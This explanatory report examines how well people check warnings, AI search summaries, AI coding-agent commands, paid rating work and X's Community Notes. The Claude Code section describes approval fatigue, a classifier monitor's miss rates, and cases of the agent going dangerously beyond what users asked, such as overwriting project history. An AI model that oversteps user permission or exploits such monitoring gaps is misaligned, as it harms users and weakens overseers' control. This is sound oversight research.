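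Interactive exercises may help people who finish them. Employees who had finished one had 19% lower odds of clicking a later phishing link than employees who had seen one but not finished it. Those who finished may simply have been more careful, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because employees who finished the static pages did no better than those who didn't.

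Training is meant for people who can't recognise a fake email, and it can't help those who close the page without reading it. It might not have helped everyone who read it either, since a believable fake email about vacation policy looks much like a real one.

### Moving the decision into the software

Browser makers could also stop asking. Firefox was already doing this in 2013 when an otherwise safe page tried to load an advert or other content from a site on the malware list. It blocked that content and showed the rest of the page without a warning. Chrome replaced the whole page with a malware warning, which people may not have believed if they trusted the site. Akhawe and Felt suspect this is why the click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning varied from 11% in some weeks to 25% in others.

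Chrome gave users less choice than Firefox did about certificate warnings. It came with a list of important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, where users could not click through the warning. Blocks of this kind made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only 1% of Firefox's.

A block works even when the user pays little attention, but it has to be right nearly every time because the user can't overrule it. PayPal is unlikely to get its certificate wrong, so a certificate error there is a good reason to block the page. A small club may well have forgotten to renew its certificate, and a browser that blocked every such site would lock people out of many harmless pages. Browsers still left those cases to the user, who often knew no more about certificates than before.

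### Do people open the sources an AI cites?

AI search summaries link to their sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those results pages, about as rarely as Chrome users had clicked "Help me understand".

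People were also less likely to click an ordinary search result when there was a summary (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one), and more likely to end their browsing session (26%, compared with 16%). The summaries may not have caused all of this, because some kinds of search produced them more often. For example, 60% of searches that began with a question word produced one, compared with 18% of all searches.

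The 1% is probably a little too low. Pew Research Center had to repeat the searches in April to see what the summaries cited, and some summaries may have changed by then. It recorded only the first three sources in each summary and looked only at the next page a person visited. The 1% also leaves out other ways a person might check a summary, such as opening an ordinary result, searching again in different words, or asking a pharmacist.

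Google called the study's method flawed and its searches "not representative of Search traffic" in a statement quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Google's head of search later wrote in a blog post, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025), that total clicks from Google to other websites had been "relatively stable" over the year. Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that Google gave no figures to support this. Total clicks could also stay the same while almost nobody opened the sources under a summary, so the total doesn't measure how often people check.

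A better defence of these readers is that many had no need to check. According to heise online's *Google's AI search*, Google concedes that people may not click a link after asking a simple factual question, such as when the next full moon is. If the date is wrong, most people lose nothing. Other readers already half know the answer, or can see it confirmed in the search results below the summary.

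Opening a source protects people only if they do it when the summary is wrong and the mistake would hurt them. Suppose readers see 10,000 summaries, 500 of them wrong, and open a source 100 times. If they click at random, only about five of those clicks will be on wrong summaries. If they click only when the summary is wrong, they could catch 100 errors, a fifth of the total, with the same amount of checking. Pew Research Center didn't record which summaries were wrong, so its data can't distinguish these cases. Yazan and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for pessimism, since participants looked elsewhere no more often when the chatbot was wrong.

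People report much more checking than browsing records show. *Alignment Debt* surveyed AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had problems with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified what AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the others. These users may be more careful than American searchers, and some may have exaggerated. The survey and the browsing records could also both be accurate, because someone who checks one answer in a hundred can honestly say they verify what AI tells them.

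### Approving an AI's commands

Unlike a search summary, an AI agent can do damage before anyone has read its work. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, can run commands on a user's computer, including ones that delete files or send private data elsewhere. In its original default mode, it asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

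Many users had arranged not to be asked. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. This is more telling than a high approval rate, which could occur even if people read every command, since most commands are probably harmless.

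To find out whether people would notice a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command they were shown. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a *classifier*, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both to approve every command would have raised the total blocked only to 943.

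Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They can't have forgotten what a dangerous command looks like within one session, so they seem to have become less diligent. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, and testers who got through that many requests may have been hastier to begin with.

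The test probably makes people look less careful than they are, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and so had nothing to lose. The same problem affected early studies of browser warnings. In one that Akhawe and Felt discuss, 46% of participants said they had clicked through the warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. A developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. Even so, the testers were professionals who knew someone was evaluating their work, and more than six in seven approved the command.

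The classifier also has to let harmless commands through. One that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. In these misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the classifier could weaken oversight for someone who reviews every action carefully.

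Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in these results. In the announcement that reports the study, Anthropic also promotes auto mode by saying that business customers using it complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic made the comparison with human reviewers itself, though outside companies have worked with it to test the classifier. One of them, Apollo Research, attacked the classifier with artificial examples of dangerous behaviour, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

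Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer work. Also, an AI model graded the sessions.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. As with the browsers, the software now makes most decisions. Users can still switch back to approving each action.

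### Why people read plans but not commands

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it starts work. The same users rejected 39% of these plans but 3% of requests to run a single command, so they were clearly willing to say no to one kind of request.

One likely reason is that a plan is easier to judge than a command. Suppose someone asks for a faster checkout page and gets a plan to rebuild the whole shop. They can see at once that this isn't what they wanted, and nobody is better placed to say so. To judge a command, they need to know what each part does and what else is on the computer. Some users could work this out, but it might take them several minutes, and the command is almost certainly harmless.

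Users also have more to gain from reading a plan than a command. If the plan is wrong, they may lose an afternoon to work they didn't want unless they ask for a different one. Refusing a command usually just delays the job. There are also far more commands to read. Anthropic says developers can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission requests, often in the middle of other work.

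People probably also learn how often each kind of request should be rejected. Someone who rejects 39% of plans often finds a reason to object. At a rejection rate of 3%, they would approve about 32 commands for each one they refused, and most of those refusals wouldn't prevent a disaster. Browser users similarly heeded malware warnings, which were nearly always right, but ignored many certificate warnings, which were often wrong.

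The 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch. Some users will have rejected a reasonable plan because they changed their minds or wanted to add something. Anthropic didn't report a test with a dangerous step hidden in a plan, and a user thinking about whether the plan suits them could easily miss such a step.

In auto mode, people see far fewer permission requests. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks for manual approval again. These requests should get more attention because they are rarer and come with a sign that something may be wrong. But Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many requests. Asking less often won't be enough unless the request also makes it easier to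 see what the command would do.

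## Can pay and planted errors keep paid raters careful?

Unlike a browser maker, an employer of paid raters can choose who does the work, test them as they go, and pay more for better results. Much of the evidence on whether this works comes from *crowdsourcing* platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where companies and researchers pay strangers small sums for short tasks such as labelling a picture or filling in a survey. The employer rarely meets these people and sees little beyond their answers. Researchers interviewed for *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) called quality control one of their biggest concerns.

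### Screening and attention checks

Employers often begin by screening out people who can't do the work. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) used paid workers to judge the sources cited for facts in Wikidata, an online database. The workers first had to fill in four blanks to show they knew the language of the sources. A rater can take care over a test like this and then rush the actual rating.

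In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) recruited only people who had already qualified for drawing boxes around objects in pictures. They asked these workers to box every face in photos containing 1 to 14 faces. The more faces a photo had, the more of them the workers missed. The workers all knew how to box a face, so tiredness or haste probably explains much of the decline, though small faces were also harder to box.

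An *attention check* is an instruction placed among ordinary questions, such as "choose 'disagree' here". It catches people who click at random, but a rater can pass by reading just enough of each question to spot the instruction. A chatbot can pass too. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed such checks for inattentive humans, and that language models are good at following instructions. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave a survey containing 12 tests, including an attention check, to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. Five tests caught many of the agents and almost none of the people, but the attention check was not one of them.

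### Gold questions

Gold questions test the work itself by mixing in items whose answers are already known. In the Wikidata study, each task had six sources to judge, and the researchers had already judged two of them. They marked the work for rejection if a worker's answers on those two didn't match their own. A worker who can't tell which two are gold has to judge all six carefully.

Workers can learn to recognise gold questions if there are too few of them. The researchers set aside 45 of every 385 sources as gold, which had to fill a third of the places in every task. On average, each gold source would come up nearly four times as often as an ordinary one. A worker alone might not see a repeat until the 23rd task, but several workers comparing notes could spot repeats much sooner. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding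 workers can easily exploit a small gold set. Employers can make more gold questions cheaply by altering old ones whose answers they know.

The right difficulty for a gold question is also hard to choose. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good workers did much better than poor ones on harder tasks, but hardly any better on easy ones. An easy gold question therefore catches only the most careless people, while a hard one also fails careful people who make an honest mistake. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) applies the method to raters who choose the better of two AI answers, and recommends pairs where the right choice is highly certain. This protects raters from losing money over a reasonable disagreement, but those pairs are probably among the easiest.

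### When does higher pay improve the work?

In a 2009 experiment, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that higher pay led people on Mechanical Turk to do more tasks, but not to do them better. They suggested that people judge what the work is worth by what the employer offers, so those on higher rates don't feel they owe extra care.

Later studies did find that higher pay improved the quality of work. Hettiachchi and colleagues note in their review that the early experiments mostly used easy tasks, and that some pay differences may have been too small to matter. Pay improved quality on tasks where extra time or effort makes the answer better. The effect also depended on the worker. One study found that very keen and very uninterested people hardly responded to pay, while those in between improved.

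People usually check an AI's answers better when they put in more effort, so higher pay could help, but only if it depends on the quality of their work rather than being a flat rate. Payment per task gives raters a reason to rush. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but a contractor can still use quotas to make raters hurry, as the Gemini raters found when their time for each response halved.

Even pay that depends on quality can backfire. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried several ways of paying workers to draw boxes around faces in photos, all averaging about 4 cents a face. They scored each photo by how closely the workers' boxes overlapped with the correct ones, counting a missed face as zero. Workers averaged 73.7 out of 100 when they got a fixed price for each photo, but 59.5 when they were guaranteed only 4 cents a photo and could earn the rest as a bonus for correct boxes. Workers on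 the bonus plan could take the 4 cents and move on to the next photo, and the researchers suspect that they didn't want to do the extra work without guaranteed pay.

Setting the price in advance according to the number of faces didn't help either. The average was 69.1, and workers chose the crowded, better-paid photos first.

Only one of the standard methods they tried, *visible gold*, beat the fixed price. After each gold question, workers saw their score and the correct boxes beside their own. The average rose to 75.5, even though workers spent slightly less time on each photo. The feedback may have improved their ability more than their diligence, by teaching them what a good box looked like. A later version, which added warnings and bonuses and adjusted how often it tested each worker, improved accuracy by about 7.5% over the fixed price.

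Bonuses can work in other settings. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* cites an experiment in which rewards tied to gold questions made workers more accurate. It also describes payment schemes that encourage people to skip questions they aren't confident about, so someone who is trying but doesn't know the answer has a better option than guessing. But *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, notes that most research has looked at one aspect of quality at a time, so there is less evidence on which combinations work best.

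### Comparing raters with each other

An employer who doesn't know the right answer can give the same question to several raters and take a majority vote. If each rater is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three raters and 94.2% of the time with five.

Majority voting is a poor way to catch errors that most raters miss. If each of three raters has a 30% chance of noticing a mistake in an AI's answer, a majority will notice it only 22% of the time. The employer would do better to recheck the answer whenever any of the three objects, which would catch 66% of mistakes but also produce more false alarms.

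Repeated answers also let the employer grade raters by how often they agree with each other. But a lazy rater can agree with others by always choosing the most common answer. If an AI is right 90% of the time, raters who mark everything "correct" will agree with each other on every question.

*Peer prediction* pays raters for agreement that they could reach only by looking at the question. In one version, a rater gains when their rating matches another rater's on the same question, and loses when it matches that rater's on a different question. People who mark everything "correct" match in both cases, so their gains and losses cancel out. If 90% of the answers being rated are right, two raters who catch every error always match on the same question but match on different questions 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for two right answers plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two wrong ones). They earn the difference,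 which averages 0.18 of the full reward per question.

If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the same perfect raters earn 0.02, because even careful raters give the same answer on nearly every item. Peer prediction doesn't need known answers, but it is still subject to incentive collapse.

Paying raters for matching each other more often on the same question than on different ones also fails if they share a shortcut. Two people who copy the same chatbot will match in this way, so they get paid as if they had done the work. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose that the employer ask a chatbot the questions too, and compare raters only across questions to which it gave the same answer. If the chatbot answered A to all of these, raters who copied it would match just as often on different questions as on the same one,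 and would earn nothing. Raters who made their own judgments would still agree about which questions needed a different answer.

To test this, they took real datasets and replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. On a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between pairs of AI answers, ordinary peer prediction scored a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen cheater 70% of the time. The new method did so 85% of the time, and a coin toss would do so half the time. On three sets of judgments about hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points.

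The method worked best when the employer's chatbot was the same model the cheaters used, but an employer may not know which model that is. Some of the original raters also scored below the average cheater, so docking pay based on these scores would punish some people who had done nothing wrong.

Researchers have started applying the same idea to AI models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a model's answer earns a higher score if it helps an expert model predict what other models answered.

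### Why people miss rare errors even when they try

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*. They have since found it in trained radiologists and airport security staff, who look for much rarer targets than those in most laboratory studies. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the share of cases with a target at well below 1% in both cancer screening and baggage checks.

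One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. Another is that their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of displays contained a target and concluded that mind wandering accounted for most of the missed rare targets. Mind wandering isn't a decision to save effort, so this failure falls somewhere between being unable to check and not bothering to.

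*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews many failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly. Showing searchers which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at made no difference, nor did making them wait before answering. Filming them helped overall, but rare targets remained harder to find than common ones. Asking people to pick out whatever looked most like a target did remove that difference, but airport screeners would then have to pick out something suspicious in every bag. When another team asked people whether the item they had picked was really a target, the difference returned.

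Motivation does seem to matter, though. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the effect, so better pay may help even when people are already trying.

Another way to reduce the effect is to make targets less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. The only one that helped was a burst of pictures with frequent targets, followed by feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

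Many countries already require airports to plant targets using a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. Screeners who spot it immediately see a message that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. Airports use the system mainly for training and monitoring, but Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

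Researchers asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. In one part of the session, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and showed students where it was after they answered. Students then found more of the real Ts, with no detectable rise in false alarms. In a later version with two targets, a T and an O, extra planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68% to 76%. Students looked first at shapes resembling the target that had been planted more often, but they did not examine more of the display.

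Checking text differs from searching a picture, so the effect may be larger or smaller for people who rate AI answers. But a rater checking an AI that is wrong 1% of the time faces a similar problem, since nearly every careful check finds no error.

### Paying for planted errors

The bonus scheme that Yin and colleagues propose to fix incentive collapse also relies on planted errors. They call a task with a planted error a *sentinel task*, and raters don't know in advance which tasks are sentinels.

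Suppose a share *ρ* of tasks are sentinels and each pays a bonus *b*, which is worth *u*(*b*) to the rater. At effort *e*, the rater catches a wrong suggestion with probability *q*(*e*) and bears a burden *c*(*e*). A rational rater keeps adding effort until

*ρ* × *u*(*b*) × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

The left side is how much a little more effort raises the expected bonus, and the right side is how much it raises the rater's burden. The AI's own error rate appears on neither side, so a better AI doesn't weaken the incentive.

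In the simple case used earlier, effort *e* is also the chance of catching an error, the burden is *e*²/2, and the rater cares only about average earnings. The rater's best effort is *e* = *ρb*. If *ρ* = 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus for catching one is *b* = 10, effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The rater catches half the sentinels, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task, whatever the AI's error rate.

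Here is how this compares with paying for every correct output, when both schemes produce an effort of 0.5:

| AI error rate | Real errors caught per 1,000 tasks, with sentinels | Sentinel bonuses paid per 1,000 tasks | Bonus cost per real error caught | Cost per real error caught when paying for correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5 | 250 | 5.3 | 95 |
| 1% | 4.75 | 250 | 53 | 9,950 |
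| 0.1% | 0.475 | 250 | 526 | 999,500 |

Sentinels keep the cost per task fixed, but the cost of catching each real error still rises as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer pays 526 in bonuses for each real error caught, plus the cost of making the sentinels. That could be worth paying to catch errors in drug doses but not in film recommendations.

The employer could also use fewer sentinels and pay more for each. With 1% sentinels and a bonus of 50, effort is again 0.5 and the expected bonus is again 0.25. The employer would have fewer errors to plant, but a rater who did 100 tasks would usually see only one or two sentinels and might well see none. Someone who needs a steady income would value this uncertain bonus less, so the employer might have to pay more.

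Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated raters programmed to respond to bonuses, so their results don't show how real people would behave. In one test, the simulated raters responded only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the employer expected, and the scheme still produced more precise survey estimates for the same budget than methods that ignored incentives. In Hettiachchi and colleagues' experiment, the workers who could earn a bonus did worse than those with a guaranteed price.

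### What planted errors can't do

If raters can recognise sentinels, they can collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. If an employer plants an answer telling a patient to take 400 ibuprofen tablets, any rater will spot it at a glance, without learning to look up whether ibuprofen is safe with ramipril. Yin and colleagues show that a rater's effort on ordinary tasks depends on how likely those tasks seem to be sentinels. A bonus of 10 produces no effort on ordinary tasks if raters can always tell them from sentinels, and an effort of only 0.1 if raters think an ordinary-looking task has a 1% chance of being a sentinel, even if 5% of all tasks are sentinels.

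Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make realistic sentinels. The employer can alter correct AI answers, which is easy to do in large numbers but may leave a recognisable pattern. Or it can reuse mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. These look authentic because they are real errors, but they leave out any mistake that nobody noticed.

Even realistic planted errors may only make raters better at catching errors of the same kind. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for both a T and an O. Students for whom the researchers planted only one of the letters got better at finding that letter but not the other. T and O are an extreme case because they look so different. In Wolfe's experiment with bursts of frequent targets, people searching for guns and knives still benefited when the planted weapons weren't the same ones as the real targets. By analogy,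 planting wrong drug doses might help raters catch other wrong doses, but not invented court cases.

The employer also has to know the right answer to every sentinel. This is easy for a wrong pump or a misquoted law, but much harder for a new mathematical argument that the employer's experts can't follow. The employer can create one known error by altering a correct step, but that doesn't show whether the rest of the argument is sound.

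Anyone who plants errors must also keep them from people who might act on them. An employer can remove them from a rater's finished work before using it, and an airport can tell its screener that the gun in the X-ray image wasn't real. But a company can't safely give patients false medical advice to see whether they check it.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can now avoid most of the work by giving it to a chatbot. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues report that by 2025, 34% of participants in a study on Prolific said they had used them for open-ended questions.

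Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, and 44 of them had seen answers they believed came from a chatbot. The most common clues were the writing style and an unusually fast finish, neither of which proves that a chatbot was used. The number who received such answers could be higher, because some researchers may not have looked for them. Of the 155 people whose responses the team analysed, including some without crowdsourcing experience, nine admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

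In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) report that 45% of their Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but one answer included the words "I don’t experience confusion in the same way humans do". Asking people not to use chatbots helps only partly. In a study that Rilla and colleagues cite, up to 24% still used them when asked not to.

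Some people have an AI agent read the survey questions and fill in all the answers for them. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues looked for such agents on seven survey platforms, using the five tests that had worked best. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one test, compared with 2.4% of in-person respondents. On Mechanical Turk, which the researchers reached through CloudResearch, 41% failed. The other five platforms fell between 9% and 20%. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

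These figures are consistent with the higher ones for copying and pasting, because the tests may miss someone who asks a chatbot and then types in the answer. The tests also failed to catch an agent whose designer knew what the tests were. That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so nobody would have made money from using it, but that protection will weaken if agents become cheaper.

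Most of this evidence comes from surveys and writing tasks. Chatbot use may be harder to detect among people who rate AI answers, because a choice between A and B has no writing style to reveal it. Raters are also often paid for their time, and they can easily use a chatbot to look busy.

A rater who asks a chatbot won't necessarily give worse answers. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate. But the employer could run the chatbot directly for much less than a rater's wage. And if the employer wants to know what people prefer, a chatbot's answer can't replace a person's.

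Using one AI to check another is riskiest when both make the same mistakes. Suppose an employer plants errors by altering correct answers. A rater who relies on a chatbot might catch these and earn the bonuses, but miss the first AI's real errors because the chatbot makes them too. Planting the AI's own past mistakes would be a better test, since a chatbot prone to the same mistakes would miss some of them.

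## How well do unpaid volunteers check facts?

Volunteers, unlike paid raters, choose what to check and can stop at any time. The best evidence on how well they check facts comes from Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, which began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can study them.

### How a note gets onto a post

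Any X user can ask for a note on a post. A note is a short correction, usually with a link to a source. People who sign up as contributors start by rating other people's notes, and can write their own once they have rated enough successfully. Contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows the note to everyone only if it scores well enough. Until then only contributors see it, usually under the label "Needs More Ratings".

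A simple majority vote would let the larger political side approve its own notes and bury the other side's. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced a *bridging algorithm* instead, which favours notes that people rate helpful even though they usually disagree with each other. X doesn't ask contributors about their politics. The scoring model estimates each person's viewpoint from how they rated earlier notes. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the core formula, which in words is

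*predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Every hour, X refits the model to find the values that best match all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. If people like a note because it suits their side, the last term accounts for most of their support, and only the remainder counts towards the note's helpfulness. To appear on the post, a note generally needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass some smaller tests.

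Suppose every rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1, and the model expects each of them to give an average note 0.2. Three notes come in:

| Note | "Helpful" ratings from the +1 side | "Helpful" ratings from the −1 side | Share "helpful" | Helpfulness score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.41 | Yes |
| B | 20 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 80% | 0.22 | No |
| C | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 0.25 | Not yet |

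All the other ratings are "not helpful". Note A averages 0.8 on both sides, which is 0.6 more than expected. The penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note, so A's score is 0.6 × 20/29, or 0.41.

Note B has the same share of "helpful" ratings, but the sides disagree completely. The model can fit these ratings by giving the note a viewpoint of 0.5, which adds 0.5 to the prediction for the +1 side and subtracts 0.5 for the other. A helpfulness of only 0.3 then fits every rating, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The penalty reduces this helpfulness to about 0.22. Even a thousand more supporters from the +1 side couldn't raise it above 0.3.

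All four raters found note C helpful, but with so few ratings its score is 0.8 × 4/13, or 0.25. It would pass if six more people, split evenly between the sides, also found it helpful.

The score measures agreement between the two sides rather than truth, so an accurate note can fail because one side dislikes it. A false note could also pass if both sides believe it.

### How many notes get through, and how fast?

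According to Laprevotte's data, X showed 10.7% of the notes that people and AI programs wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, cites a slightly lower share, 8.3%, for January 2021 to January 2025.

Many notes fail because too few people rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note effectively needs about 10 ratings to appear, and that 54% of the notes stuck at "Needs More Ratings" had fewer. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that had passed every core test except the one for helpfulness. About a third, like note C, would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% received no more ratings from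 established contributors after the first day. Some volunteers had checked these notes, but too few others joined them before interest in the post faded.

Laprevotte proposes showing a note if its ratings provide evidence at least as strong, on eight measures, as the ratings of at least five notes X has already shown. On past data, this rule would have shown 35,945 more notes. Raters whom X had picked at random found these about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had shown (86% and 87% "helpful"). But adding the rule to X's system also made cheating easier. Five coordinated accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted shown, up from 4.0%.

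Estimates of how long Community Notes take to appear on X differ so much that they must be measuring different things. Fortune's *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (2025) reports that the average fell from over 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. The Oversight Board cites an average of 26 hours for 2021 to early 2025. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of September 2025 to March 2026 by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, found a median of about six hours between someone writing a note and the first verdict on it. The mean was over 21 hours, because some notes took days. The median fell from about 7.5 hours to about 5 during those months.

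The notes that X shows seem to be mostly accurate on at least one subject, COVID-19 vaccines. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Matthew Allen and colleagues, who found that 97% of the notes they examined on these vaccines were entirely accurate. That is encouraging, because many people hold false beliefs about the vaccines, but we can infer little from it about notes on very recent events, such as a war that has just begun.

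Notes also reduce sharing. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62%. But Laprevotte cites evidence that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If a note halves the remaining 20%, it prevents only about a tenth of the total.

### When AI writes the notes

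In September 2025 X let an AI program write notes for the first time. Outside developers can run these programs too. Each program receives a list of posts that users have questioned, researches them and proposes notes, which volunteers then rate like any others. X lets a program submit more notes if volunteers like its work, measured by the share of its notes that X shows minus the share that volunteers reject. A program can submit 50 notes a day if the difference is 10 percentage points, and 500 if it is 20.

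By September 2026 X was showing 86% more notes a day than a year earlier, according to Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes for X's owner. In June 2026 X's own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown. R Street Institute found no sign by March that AI notes were displacing human ones, which stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 a month. Chatbots may still have reduced volunteering, perhaps because people who can ask one see less need to request or write a note. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes research showing that the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell in the three months after X launched its chatbot, Grok.

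AI has sped up writing notes more than rating them. X's AI writer submitted its note first on 60% of the posts that another writer also covered. But in R Street Institute's data, the median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

Volunteers approve more notes per rating when AI writes them. In R Street Institute's data, X showed 18.0% of AI notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Volunteers gave 304 ratings for every AI note shown, compared with 908 for every human one, including ratings of notes that X didn't show. These figures overstate the difference in quality if human notes simply attract more readers, and human notes did have more raters on average in a later sample. X also trained its AI writer on what volunteers had found helpful, so the writer may partly have learned to sound neutral and well sourced.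 However, Miller and colleagues cite an evaluation of another AI writer that allowed for differences in exposure and still found its notes better than the human average.

Even so, AI notes gave volunteers a lot of extra work. R Street Institute estimates that they spent about 43,100 hours rating AI notes in seven months, assuming a minute and a half per rating. They spent about 6,900 of those hours rating notes as unnecessary, often because the AI had fact-checked a joke. X's writer now deletes its own note if the first few ratings, sometimes only three, suggest that the note will fail.

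X also asked volunteers to do more than rate. In February 2026 it introduced "collaborative notes", which Grok drafts and then revises using contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. The suggestions improved the drafts, but X showed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Each revision counts as a new note, which may explain part of the gap, but a bigger reason is probably that few people took part. The median collaborative note had five raters, while the median human note had 23. When a note had a second version, only 41% of those who rated the first also rated the second. Almost half of the suggestions contained nothing verifiable.

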